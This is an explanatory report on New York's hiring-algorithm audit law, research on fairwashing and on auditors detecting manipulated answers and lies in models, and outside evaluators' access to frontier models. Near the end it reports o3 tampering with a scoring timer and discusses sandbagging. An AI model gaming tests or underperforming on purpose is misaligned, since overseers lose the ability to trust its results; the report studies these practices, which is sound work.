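An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. In DCWP's main worked example, a vendor collects records from its customers and gives them to an auditor. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The rules set no minimum for any one employer's share of the data. According to the city's guidance, the employers needn't be hiring for the same kind of job.

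In the following invented example, two employers use the same software.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Men's rate | Women's rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 50% | 47% | 0.94 |

Both employers may post the pooled ratio of 0.94, which describes Employer A reasonably well. But at Employer B, women advance at less than half the rate of men, and a woman who reads B's website before applying would not learn this.

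Because both employers select men at the same rate, the pooled ratio is the average of their separate ratios, weighted by each employer's share of the women who applied: 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.94. The ratio would fall below 0.80 only if Employer B supplied more than a third of the women in the pool, which a small employer in a large vendor's pool will hardly ever do.

Pooling can also make fair employers look biased. Suppose one employer has 900 male and 100 female applicants and selects 80% of each group, while another has 100 male and 900 female applicants and selects 20% of each group. Together they select 740 of 1,000 men and 260 of 1,000 women, so the pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.35.

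There is still a good case for letting employers pool data. A firm that hires 15 people a year can't produce meaningful ratios for 14 combinations of race and sex, and a firm about to use a tool for the first time has no records. A pooled audit can also reveal a fault in the software that shows up at every employer. But an applicant can't learn from it how one employer uses that software, and the law has each employer post the result as if it described that employer's own use. Where there is enough data, publishing each employer's own ratio beside the pooled one would fix much of this problem.

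Mixing different jobs in an audit causes similar problems. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

### What a missing audit means

Wright and colleagues ran the first large search for audit reports and the notices the law requires. About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

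The figures don't show that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues listed seven reasons why a search might come up empty. Two are innocent, since the employer may not use an AEDT or may send its notices by email or post, which the rules allow. Three would usually mean a violation: the employer hasn't heard of the law, is using a tool while it looks for an auditor, or has an audit but has decided that posting it is too risky. The remaining two could go either way. The employer may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its software falls outside the definition, or it may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find.

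An outsider can't tell these situations apart, and Wright and colleagues named the result "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that have shown they comply, but not those that don't comply, because they can't tell which of the silent employers use an AEDT.

The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the students found 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. The software may be mostly fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them or simply not published. Employers have a sensible legal reason to withhold poor results, since a posted ratio of 0.6 might help someone sue them for discrimination, and no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish.

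### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, searched for longer and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, posted by 31 employers and vendors. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection and some companies had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit.

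They also found that in 53% of the audits, at least one group's impact ratio fell below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier 96% because the 53% counts audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, 14 for combinations), so many audits will include a low one even if very few ratios are low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, where groups are often small and chance has more effect.

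Missing data is a bigger problem. Employers can't force applicants to state their race or sex, and the city doesn't let auditors infer it. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To measure the possible effect, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates each group could have had. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and none were selected, and the upper limit assumes that they all belonged to it and were all selected.

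In DCWP's own example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and their reported impact ratio is 0.84. The example also has 250 people of unknown race or sex. If the selection rate for white applicants stays fixed, the ratio for Black applicants could be as low as 0.51, if all 250 were Black and none were selected, or as high as 1.27, if all 250 were Black and all were selected.

Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. The researchers agreed that the assumption is unlikely to hold. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The 28% figure is a fairer guide, but it still measures how many ratios could have been below 0.8, not how many tools are biased.

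Some audits didn't use data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and DCWP has set no standard for producing it. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, the scores came from a random-number function, and in another, the data gave every group the same selection rate, so neither audit measured how the software treats people.

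Gerchick and colleagues also found what they called "silent duplicates", identical results where a reader would expect separate ones. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. DCI Consulting Group had conducted every audit with a silent duplicate, and all but one of those audits concerned HireVue tools. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. The duplicates may be lawful, since pooling employers' data would produce them, but a reader often couldn't tell how much of the data in one of these reports, if any, came from the company that posted the report.

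Some companies overstated what their audits showed. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". That claim was audit-washing whatever the figures were, because an audit under this law looks at only two kinds of bias, with one measure. The public version of that audit also left out the number of applicants in each group. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" in reports where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published case in which this auditor had failed anyone. Some news outlets made a similar mistake when the law took effect, telling readers that companies would have to prove their software wasn't sexist or racist.

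### What auditors told researchers

Auditors also had complaints. In late 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied the law with the American institute Data & Society. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) reported on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

One reason was that auditors often had serious trouble getting the data they thought they needed, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the interviews. Local Law 144 requires an audit but gives the auditor no right to any particular access. The employer hires the auditor, the vendor often has the records, and neither has to hand over more than the calculation needs. An auditor with a reluctant client may therefore have to work with whatever it is given. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*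 (Cen and Alur, 2024), the rules also leave it largely to the auditor, or to some future standard-setter, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The law also allows a company to use only some of its past data, such as data from certain months or regions, as long as the summary discloses this. A company can have good reasons to do so, such as a midyear change in the software. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that so much room for interpretation might let bad actors pick favorable data or comply in name only.

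The other main dispute was about definitions. Groves and colleagues also studied the public comments on DCWP's draft rules, and found that employers, auditors, civil-society groups and the agency disagreed about which tools the law should cover and what an independent audit should require. They concluded that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of an AEDT and helped keep disability, age and pregnancy out of the audits. The final definition suits employers and vendors well, because each employer decides for itself whether its tools are covered. They were entitled to comment, though, and a definition that included every spreadsheet formula would have been unworkable.

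Sixteen interviews from the law's first months can't show how common these problems were. The interviews are consistent with what Gerchick and colleagues later found in the documents, such as the random test scores and the unexplained pooling.

### The State Comptroller's audit

DCWP depended heavily on complaints to find violations, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024. In its guidance, the city tells applicants who complain to include the name and type of the tool, details of the job and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer never gave the required notice is unlikely to know that the tool exists, let alone what it's called.

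In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells audits under the law, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.) The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized DCWP's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

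The clearest evidence comes from 32 companies that both offices reviewed. DCWP had flagged one compliance issue. The Comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA, a website about these audits. Those instances may involve fewer than 17 companies, since one employer can miss several requirements. They were also only potential violations, because an outside reviewer who finds no audit on a website faces the same uncertainty as Wright's students did. And 32 companies are too few to represent employers across the city. But both offices looked at the same companies, so the comparison is a fair test of DCWP, which evidently missed a good deal that deserved a follow-up.

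DCWP committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, DCI Consulting reported. DLA Piper warned employers to expect a stricter approach.

Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff. In its November client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expected more aggressive enforcement, named algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's priorities, and advised companies to inventory their AEDTs. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing city laws.

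So far this hasn't led to any visible action under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement when they published in mid-2025, and no fine appears to have been made public by early December 2026. DCWP may have settled cases quietly or may have investigations under way.

### Why are there so few audits?

The number of audits may be small because employers have decided that the law doesn't cover their software, because nobody enforces the law and employers ignore it, or because few employers use the kind of tool it covers. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

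Weak enforcement is the best-documented explanation. A public auditor has examined it directly, and employers with bad results also had an incentive not to post them. During the law's first two years, an employer that posted a bad ratio risked a discrimination suit, while one that posted nothing risked a first penalty of at most $500 from an agency that seldom detected violations. But weak enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because it applies only to employers that use an AEDT.

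The evidence on employers' discretion is more indirect. The definition leaves room for an employer to conclude that it's exempt. Wright and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect that many employers would be confused about the law's scope or look for lawful ways to avoid it. Nobody has counted how many employers have decided they're exempt, because they don't have to tell anyone.

Employers may use the hiring tools covered by the law much less than they use AI in general, though it would be surprising if covered use were as rare as the published audits. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, and an industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. But these figures include tools that schedule interviews or store résumés, which the law doesn't cover. Wright and colleagues also didn't believe that any vendor was offering to replace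 human judgment in hiring completely.

The first and third explanations also overlap. An employer that reduces the weight of a software score until it no longer outweighs the interview has used its discretion and has also stopped using a covered tool. Outsiders cannot tell whether the law has led recruiters to pay less attention to the score, perhaps for the better, or only to describe their process differently.

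Gerchick and colleagues recommended requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool. That would make missing audits easier to find, but an employer that considers itself exempt still wouldn't register. To check such claims, someone would have to ask vendors which New York employers use their scoring software and then ask those employers how they use it. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The study might turn up some of this information.

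Employers' discretion to decide whether the law covers them probably matters more than the enforcement record suggests, because even a determined agency would have to prove how much weight an employer gave to a score. Levine's tenure may test this. If a few fines bring hundreds of new audits, weak enforcement was the main problem, because employers already knew the law covered them. If employers instead send hundreds of letters explaining why the law doesn't apply, the main problem was the law's definition of which tools it covers.

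## Can an auditor tell when a system has been made to look fair?

Under New York's law, auditors often have to work with whatever a company supplies. They may do a good job if the company is honest, but a dishonest one could make an unfair system look fair, which is called fairwashing. Since 2019, computer scientists have studied how much a company could hide this way. In their experiments, an auditor who saw only a system's answers, or only the company's explanation of them, often couldn't detect fairwashing. Independent evidence and access to the system's inner workings both help, but only under conditions that real audits may not meet.

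### Misleading explanations

Aïvodji and colleagues, who coined the term, tested whether a short list of rules could match an unfair system closely enough to pass as its explanation and still be much fairer. They measured fidelity, which is the share of people for whom the rules and the system give the same answer. They also measured the fairness gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favorable answers. (The impact ratio divides the same two rates instead of subtracting them.)

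Researchers trained one system on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and another on Florida criminal records to predict who will reoffend. For each system, they looked for rules with a gap between groups no more than half as large as the system's, then picked the ones that matched that system's predictions most often.

| Prediction | Groups compared | System's gap | Gap in the explanation | Fidelity |
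|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 91% |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 75% |

A careful auditor might reject the Florida rules, which disagree with the system about a quarter of the people. The 91% fidelity for income shouldn't reassure an auditor either, because a few cases can account for most of a gap. Suppose a system accepts 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. If a list of rules accepts 50 of the rejected women and otherwise agrees with the system, its fidelity is 95%, but its gap is only 10 points.

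Explanations of single decisions were even easier to fake. Aïvodji and colleagues studied 2,634 women whom the income model had turned down and whose closest matches in the data showed a gap between the sexes. For every one of them, they found rules that gave the same answer but had no gap. A rejected applicant who asks for a reason may therefore get one that fits her case and still learn nothing about whether the system is fair.

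The misleading rules fitted new people slightly less well than the people they were built for, which suggested a way to catch them. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested this on four datasets in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) and found that it didn't work. Explanations at least 50% less unfair than the real system still matched its decisions more than 81% of the time on the hardest dataset and more than 96% on the easiest. They did about as well on people they weren't built for, and even with a different model swapped in. The researchers suggested calculating how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that fit about equally well. If it varies a lot, the auditor shouldn't rely much on any one explanation, though this doesn't reveal whether a particular company lied.

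### Many systems fit the same answers

An auditor can ignore the explanation and test the system directly, but can't test it on every possible applicant. The auditor knows the output *h*(*x*) of the company's system *h* for each case *x* in the audited set *S*, and wants to know the gap across all possible applicants. Any other system *h′* that matches *h* on *S* would produce the same audit, however it treats everyone else.

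Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the auditor already knows that the software selects half the men. The auditor checks 100 of the women at random, finds that the software selects 50 of them, and estimates that it selects men and women at the same rate. This is probably a good estimate for the current software. But a new version could make the same decisions about those 100 women and reject all the others. It would then select only 25% of the women, and the auditor could repeat every check without noticing a change. If the new version selected all the other women instead, the rate would be 75%.

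Yan and Zhang (2022) proposed a stricter standard in *Active Fairness Auditing*. They call an audit manipulation-proof if every system that would give the same answers to the audited cases has a gap within a small margin, ε, of the auditor's estimate. Such an audit stays accurate even if the company later changes its system, as long as those answers stay the same.

An auditor can sometimes achieve this by choosing its questions well. If it knows that the software adds up points for each attribute and accepts everyone above a cutoff, it can learn about many other applicants from each answer, since someone with the same attributes plus an extra year of valuable experience can't score lower. For some rules of this kind with *d* attributes, the number of questions grows in proportion to *d* × ln(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for random sampling. With ten attributes and a margin ε of one percentage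 point, these are about 46 and 10,000, though constant factors would change both.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The auditor must know what family of models the company uses and what the applicant population looks like. The company must answer truthfully during the audit, and any later system must belong to the same family. Yan and Zhang also found that choosing the questions optimally takes too much computing to be practical, so they designed an approximation that needs nearly as few questions.

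Modern systems often break the assumption about model families. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved that if a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions beats picking them at random. The auditor then can't use one answer to predict the next. Their experiments with popular models confirmed that the more flexible ones are harder to audit securely. The researchers hoped to persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

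Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated that if a company can change any decision the auditor hasn't checked, it can widen the gap after the audit by at least (*N* − *B*)/*s*. *N* is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if reversed, *B* is the number of decisions the auditor checks, and *s* is the size of the larger group.

Suppose software selects 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women. Reversing any of the 600 rejections of men or the 360 selections of women would widen the gap, so *N* is 960. If the auditor checks 200 decisions, the gap can still grow by (960 − 200)/1,000, or 76 percentage points. If it checks 900, the gap can grow by only 6 points.

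No employer would want the 76-point increase, which would mean accepting most men and hardly any women. The formula also assumes a system that can memorize any set of decisions. In tests with ordinary models, Verma and colleagues found smaller changes than the formula allows. Checking more cases made the changes even smaller but didn't rule them out.

### Can independent evidence expose false answers?

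A company might also lie during the audit by editing the answers it gives the auditor. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the auditor detect this by collecting its own cases for which it already knows the right answers. If too many of the company's answers differ from the right ones, the auditor concludes that the company is lying.

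The auditor has to keep this evidence secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that if a company knows what the auditor expects, it can always find answers that look both fair and honest. An auditor that relies on a public dataset therefore has no protection against this kind of lie. The proof assumes that an honest company would pass the auditor's test and that some fair set of answers would pass it too.

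Secret evidence doesn't guarantee detection either. The auditor's chance of catching a company depends on how unequal the outcomes in the secret evidence are and on how many mismatches with the company's answers the auditor tolerates. A company that edits its answers to make two groups appear to do equally well has to change many of them if the evidence shows a large difference, so the edits are more likely to stand out. The auditor can't catch the edits if the evidence also shows the groups doing equally well.

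In simulations with census records and photographs of celebrities, a dishonest company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000, the company could still hide some unfairness in predicting whether someone had a job, but almost none in recognizing whether someone in a photograph was smiling. Even honest models often get employment wrong, so the company can pass off its edits as ordinary mistakes. A few extra errors look suspicious in the smile task because honest models rarely get smiles wrong.

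Hiring is probably closer to the employment case. Nobody has a list of who deserves an interview, and employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed in the job.

Small lies are particularly hard to catch. In an audit of 400 answers, half from each group, changing two answers can reduce the apparent gap between them by one percentage point, according to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026). If the auditor can verify 50 of the 400, chosen at random, it has little more than a one-in-five chance of checking either altered answer. The paper proposes a protocol that prevents the company from tailoring its changes to the auditor's questions.

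Other researchers propose hiding the auditor's questions among many others, or having the company prove cryptographically that its system is fair. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues pointed out that cryptographic methods need the company's cooperation and are technically restrictive. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that all these defenses assume the auditor is honest, and it presents a system for cases where the auditor colludes with the company. Such collusion deserves some attention when the company chooses and pays the auditor.

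### What do access, data and computing power contribute?

Auditors usually ask for more access, but they could also ask to put more questions to the system or use more computing power to analyze the answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares these options by varying all three resources together on three audit tasks.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
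|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's question | How far apart are the average answers for two groups? | Is this the system's real answer to this query? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| Queries | 4 to 100 per estimate | 1 to 1,400 per system | 100 to 3,000 per model |
| Size of the auditor's model | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

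A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, here two. The language models were versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

Another neural network, called a probe, served as the auditor. The researchers trained it on examples where they knew the truth and tested it on new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the final answer. At the next, it also received the raw score behind a classifier's answer, or a summary of the probabilities a language model assigned to the words in its reply. After that, the researchers revealed hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times.

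For the fairness gap, they measured the average error of the probe's estimate. For the other two tasks they used AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the system's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone. More queries reduced the average error in that estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor who counts *n* answers, half from each group, has a typical sampling error of about 1/√*n* when both rates are near 50%, or 10 percentage points with 100 queries and 1 point with 10,000.

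**Manipulated answers.** In half of the examples, the developer reported the answer the system had given to a different query. A probe that saw only the final answer scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the raw score to what the probe saw raised the average by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05, to roughly 0.69. That is far from reliable, though the average includes probes that had only one query per system to learn from. More data helped little after about 100 queries, and larger probes rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes.

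More answers couldn't make up for a lack of access to the hidden layers, because a "yes" looks the same whether the system gave it to this applicant or to another. To notice the switch from answers alone, the probe would have had to learn how the system works. The hidden layers, especially the first, contain traces of the query the system actually processed, so the probe could check whether it matched the one the auditor had sent.

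An auditor can therefore estimate a fairness gap using queries in place of access, but only if the answers are genuine. If the answers are false, 10,000 of them would give the auditor a very precise estimate of the wrong gap.

In the test on lies, the language models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive that the probe couldn't see. Giving the probe access to one hidden layer raised its score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 example conversations and one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035.

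Results varied between models in ways the averages don't show. Probes using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, deeper layers continued to help, and more data could make up for missing access. An access rule that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most training data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. They did no better than chance when Llama and Mistral gave wrong answers to dangerous technical questions from users who had announced harmful intentions. More training data often worsened their results on new kinds of lies, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind. An auditor with full access could easily become too confident in such a detector.

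The study's small classifiers used invented data with only five inputs per case, while real hiring software may process a whole résumé or interview. For the two classifier tasks, the researchers trained the probe on more than a thousand systems whose true gaps or false answers they already knew, and no hiring auditor has a collection like that. The hidden layers were genuine, even when they belonged to the wrong query. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking several layers would be harder than faking an answer, but they didn't test this. Better methods might get more from the same resources, so the scores don't show the best an auditor could do.

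### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a system's outputs. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. From outputs alone, they can't tell whether a language model is itself safe or a separate filter is blocking its bad answers. A developer that knows the test cases can also correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

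White-box access lets the auditor use the model's internal calculations to search for harmful inputs more efficiently. It also lets the auditor train the model a little further to check for dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted outside-the-box access, meaning access to code, training data, documents and the company's own test results. Christo Wilson's team had this kind of access at pymetrics and found that an employee could release an untested model, which no number of test applicants would have revealed.

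Three of the co-authors worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from better access. But Goyal and colleagues later found good support for the argument in two of their three tasks, detecting manipulated answers and detecting lies, where access mattered most. They also cited an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

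The study's fairness results fit Casper and colleagues' case less well. An auditor who trusts the system's answers and only wants to measure the fairness gap gains little from seeing inside. The lie-detection results also suggest that one hidden layer may be nearly as useful as all of them, so an auditor might need much less than full white-box access. But the study didn't test further training, internal documents or searches for harmful inputs, which are central to that case.

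*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which Cen co-wrote, calls black-box access the necessary minimum. It argues that output tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and accurately show how a system would behave in practice. The last point holds only if the auditor is querying the same system as everyone else, and a fairwashing company would prevent that.

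How much access an auditor needs depends on what it is looking for and how much it trusts the company. Casper and colleagues were right that auditors should at least disclose the access they had. Readers can then judge whether an auditor that reports no manipulation could have detected it.

### Trade secrets, privacy and theft

Companies have real reasons to resist giving auditors deeper access. Source code and training methods may be very valuable to competitors, and training data can include personal information about people who never agreed to let an auditor read it. An auditor who can copy a model's weights could leak or lose them.

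Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cited research that used ordinary queries to work out characteristics of a model, extract its training data or get around its safeguards. Outsiders can also collect a model's answers and train a cheaper model to imitate it, which is called distillation. A company that offers an auditor more queries instead of more access may therefore replace one risk with another.

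Casper and colleagues proposed ways to reduce these risks. An auditor could run any analysis through an interface that doesn't let it copy the weights. It could also work in a secure room, or under legal duties like those that auditors in other industries accept. These measures should ease many worries about theft, but they cost money and a leak would still be possible. They also leave the company in control of the computer, so the auditor still needs a way to confirm that the model on it is the one customers use.

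Google made a broader objection in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. It claimed that there would "always be better methods" of verifying a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for simple measurements such as a fairness gap, for which a large sample of genuine outputs is more useful than thousands of lines of code. But testing outputs isn't always better, because it can't establish that the outputs are genuine.

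### How often do companies mislead auditors?

The researchers created the unfair systems and false answers themselves, so their experiments show that a dishonest company could hide a 20-point gap, but not how many companies have done so, if any. There is no evidence that HireVue or pymetrics deceived its auditors.

The real cases that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cited involve social media. Scientists found inconsistencies in data that Meta had given them through a research program. Critics of a study on how Facebook's recommendation algorithm affects political polarization found that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it. Such discrepancies are a good reason to check a company's evidence, but they can result from mistakes or routine changes as well as deception.

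How often companies cheat matters because detectors also flag honest companies. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies cheat, and a detector catches 60% of the cheats but also flags 10% of the honest companies. It would flag 12 cheats and 98 honest companies, so only about one in nine flagged companies would have cheated. If 300 of the 1,000 companies cheated, the same detector would flag 180 cheats and 70 honest companies, so most of the flagged companies would have cheated.

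Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Successful fairwashing looks like a good audit, so counting known cases would miss the most successful ones. To estimate how common fairwashing is, researchers would have to compare what many companies gave their auditors with what their systems did for ordinary users, and the companies hold most of those records.

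## How much time, access and freedom to publish do evaluators of frontier models get?

Auditors of hiring algorithms mostly work on software that employers already use, while people who evaluate a frontier model before its release may be testing an unfinished version. They usually work from their own offices, over a connection the developer controls. The developer decides which version they get, what else they are told about it and how long they have before launch, and it often has to approve their report. Evaluators see more of the models' reasoning than they did in 2023, but they don't seem to get much more time, and developers could still block or edit some of their reports in 2026.

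Much of the public record comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, because it describes its working conditions in unusual detail. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for this work, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of which it produced in partnership with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, so METR could test them without permission, but only after their release.

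### What would adequate access look like?

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into three aspects, which are access to the model, information about the model, and time. It places grey-box access, which lets the evaluator see some of the model's internals, between black-box and white-box access. For example, the evaluator might see the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. The paper then combines the three aspects into levels of access.

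| Level | Model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including one that doesn't refuse harmful requests, with raw chain of thought | System prompt, outline of the training data, the developer's word on its own test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning and word probabilities | Also the developer's test methods and non-public settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
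| AL3 | Also full internals | Also complete internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

The raw chain of thought is the unedited reasoning text a model writes before it answers, which developers usually withhold from users. The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues based the levels partly on their own reading of the code and on what companies had disclosed, and they acknowledged that others may read the code differently. The levels are still a useful yardstick because even the lowest exceeds what most evaluators are known to have had.

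Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' time and access. Word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design. A malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to prepare a cyberattack, and an evaluator that works for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how between them. The developer's staff have to supervise the evaluation, and a month of testing can delay a launch. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

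Charnock and colleagues thought companies could manage most of these risks with safeguards much like those Casper and colleagues had proposed, and they judged AL2 already feasible for developers. Casper co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not fully independent.

### From GPT-4 to o3

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. ARC tested several early versions but couldn't fine-tune them and didn't have access to the final one. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version could handle longer texts and had other improvements relevant to the weaknesses ARC had found. It wrote that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

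*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* later said that people shouldn't consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, because it hadn't had the access necessary for a proper evaluation. It called the work an informal pilot or a research collaboration. METR had done all of it under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the release. This is roughly the reverse of audit-washing, since the evaluator was telling the public to trust its work less.

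Two years later METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini over 15 days, according to the system card OpenAI published with the models in April 2025. If those were calendar days, METR had ten or eleven working days, about half the minimum Charnock and colleagues would set. It tested earlier checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. OpenAI shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret the results of METR's own tests.

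METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. This was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. METR also detected cheating in about 1% of o3's attempts. In 5 of 24 attempts at a task that involved speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for instance by altering the timer.

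A model that games a test to raise its score might also lower its score on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but OpenAI noted in its summary that it wouldn't necessarily be visible in them, and that detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. OpenAI didn't list o3's raw chain of thought among the things it had given METR.

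A former OpenAI technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints, according to The Decoder, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models. The difference evidently mattered for GPT-4, but a later checkpoint may differ very little from the product. An outsider can find out how much has changed only by asking the developer or testing again.

### GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol

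OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access for GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists early checkpoints, selected internal results and, for groups testing biological and cyber risks, versions with fewer safeguards. Several groups could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI didn't say how many days any group had. METR used the model's reasoning in its assessment and also relied on assertions it had requested from OpenAI through what it called an assurance checklist.

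GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that came out that November, is the best-documented case, because METR published a log:

- **November 4:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **November 5:** It received access to that checkpoint with visible reasoning, and sent OpenAI its checklist.
- **November 7:** It received another checkpoint, also with visible reasoning.
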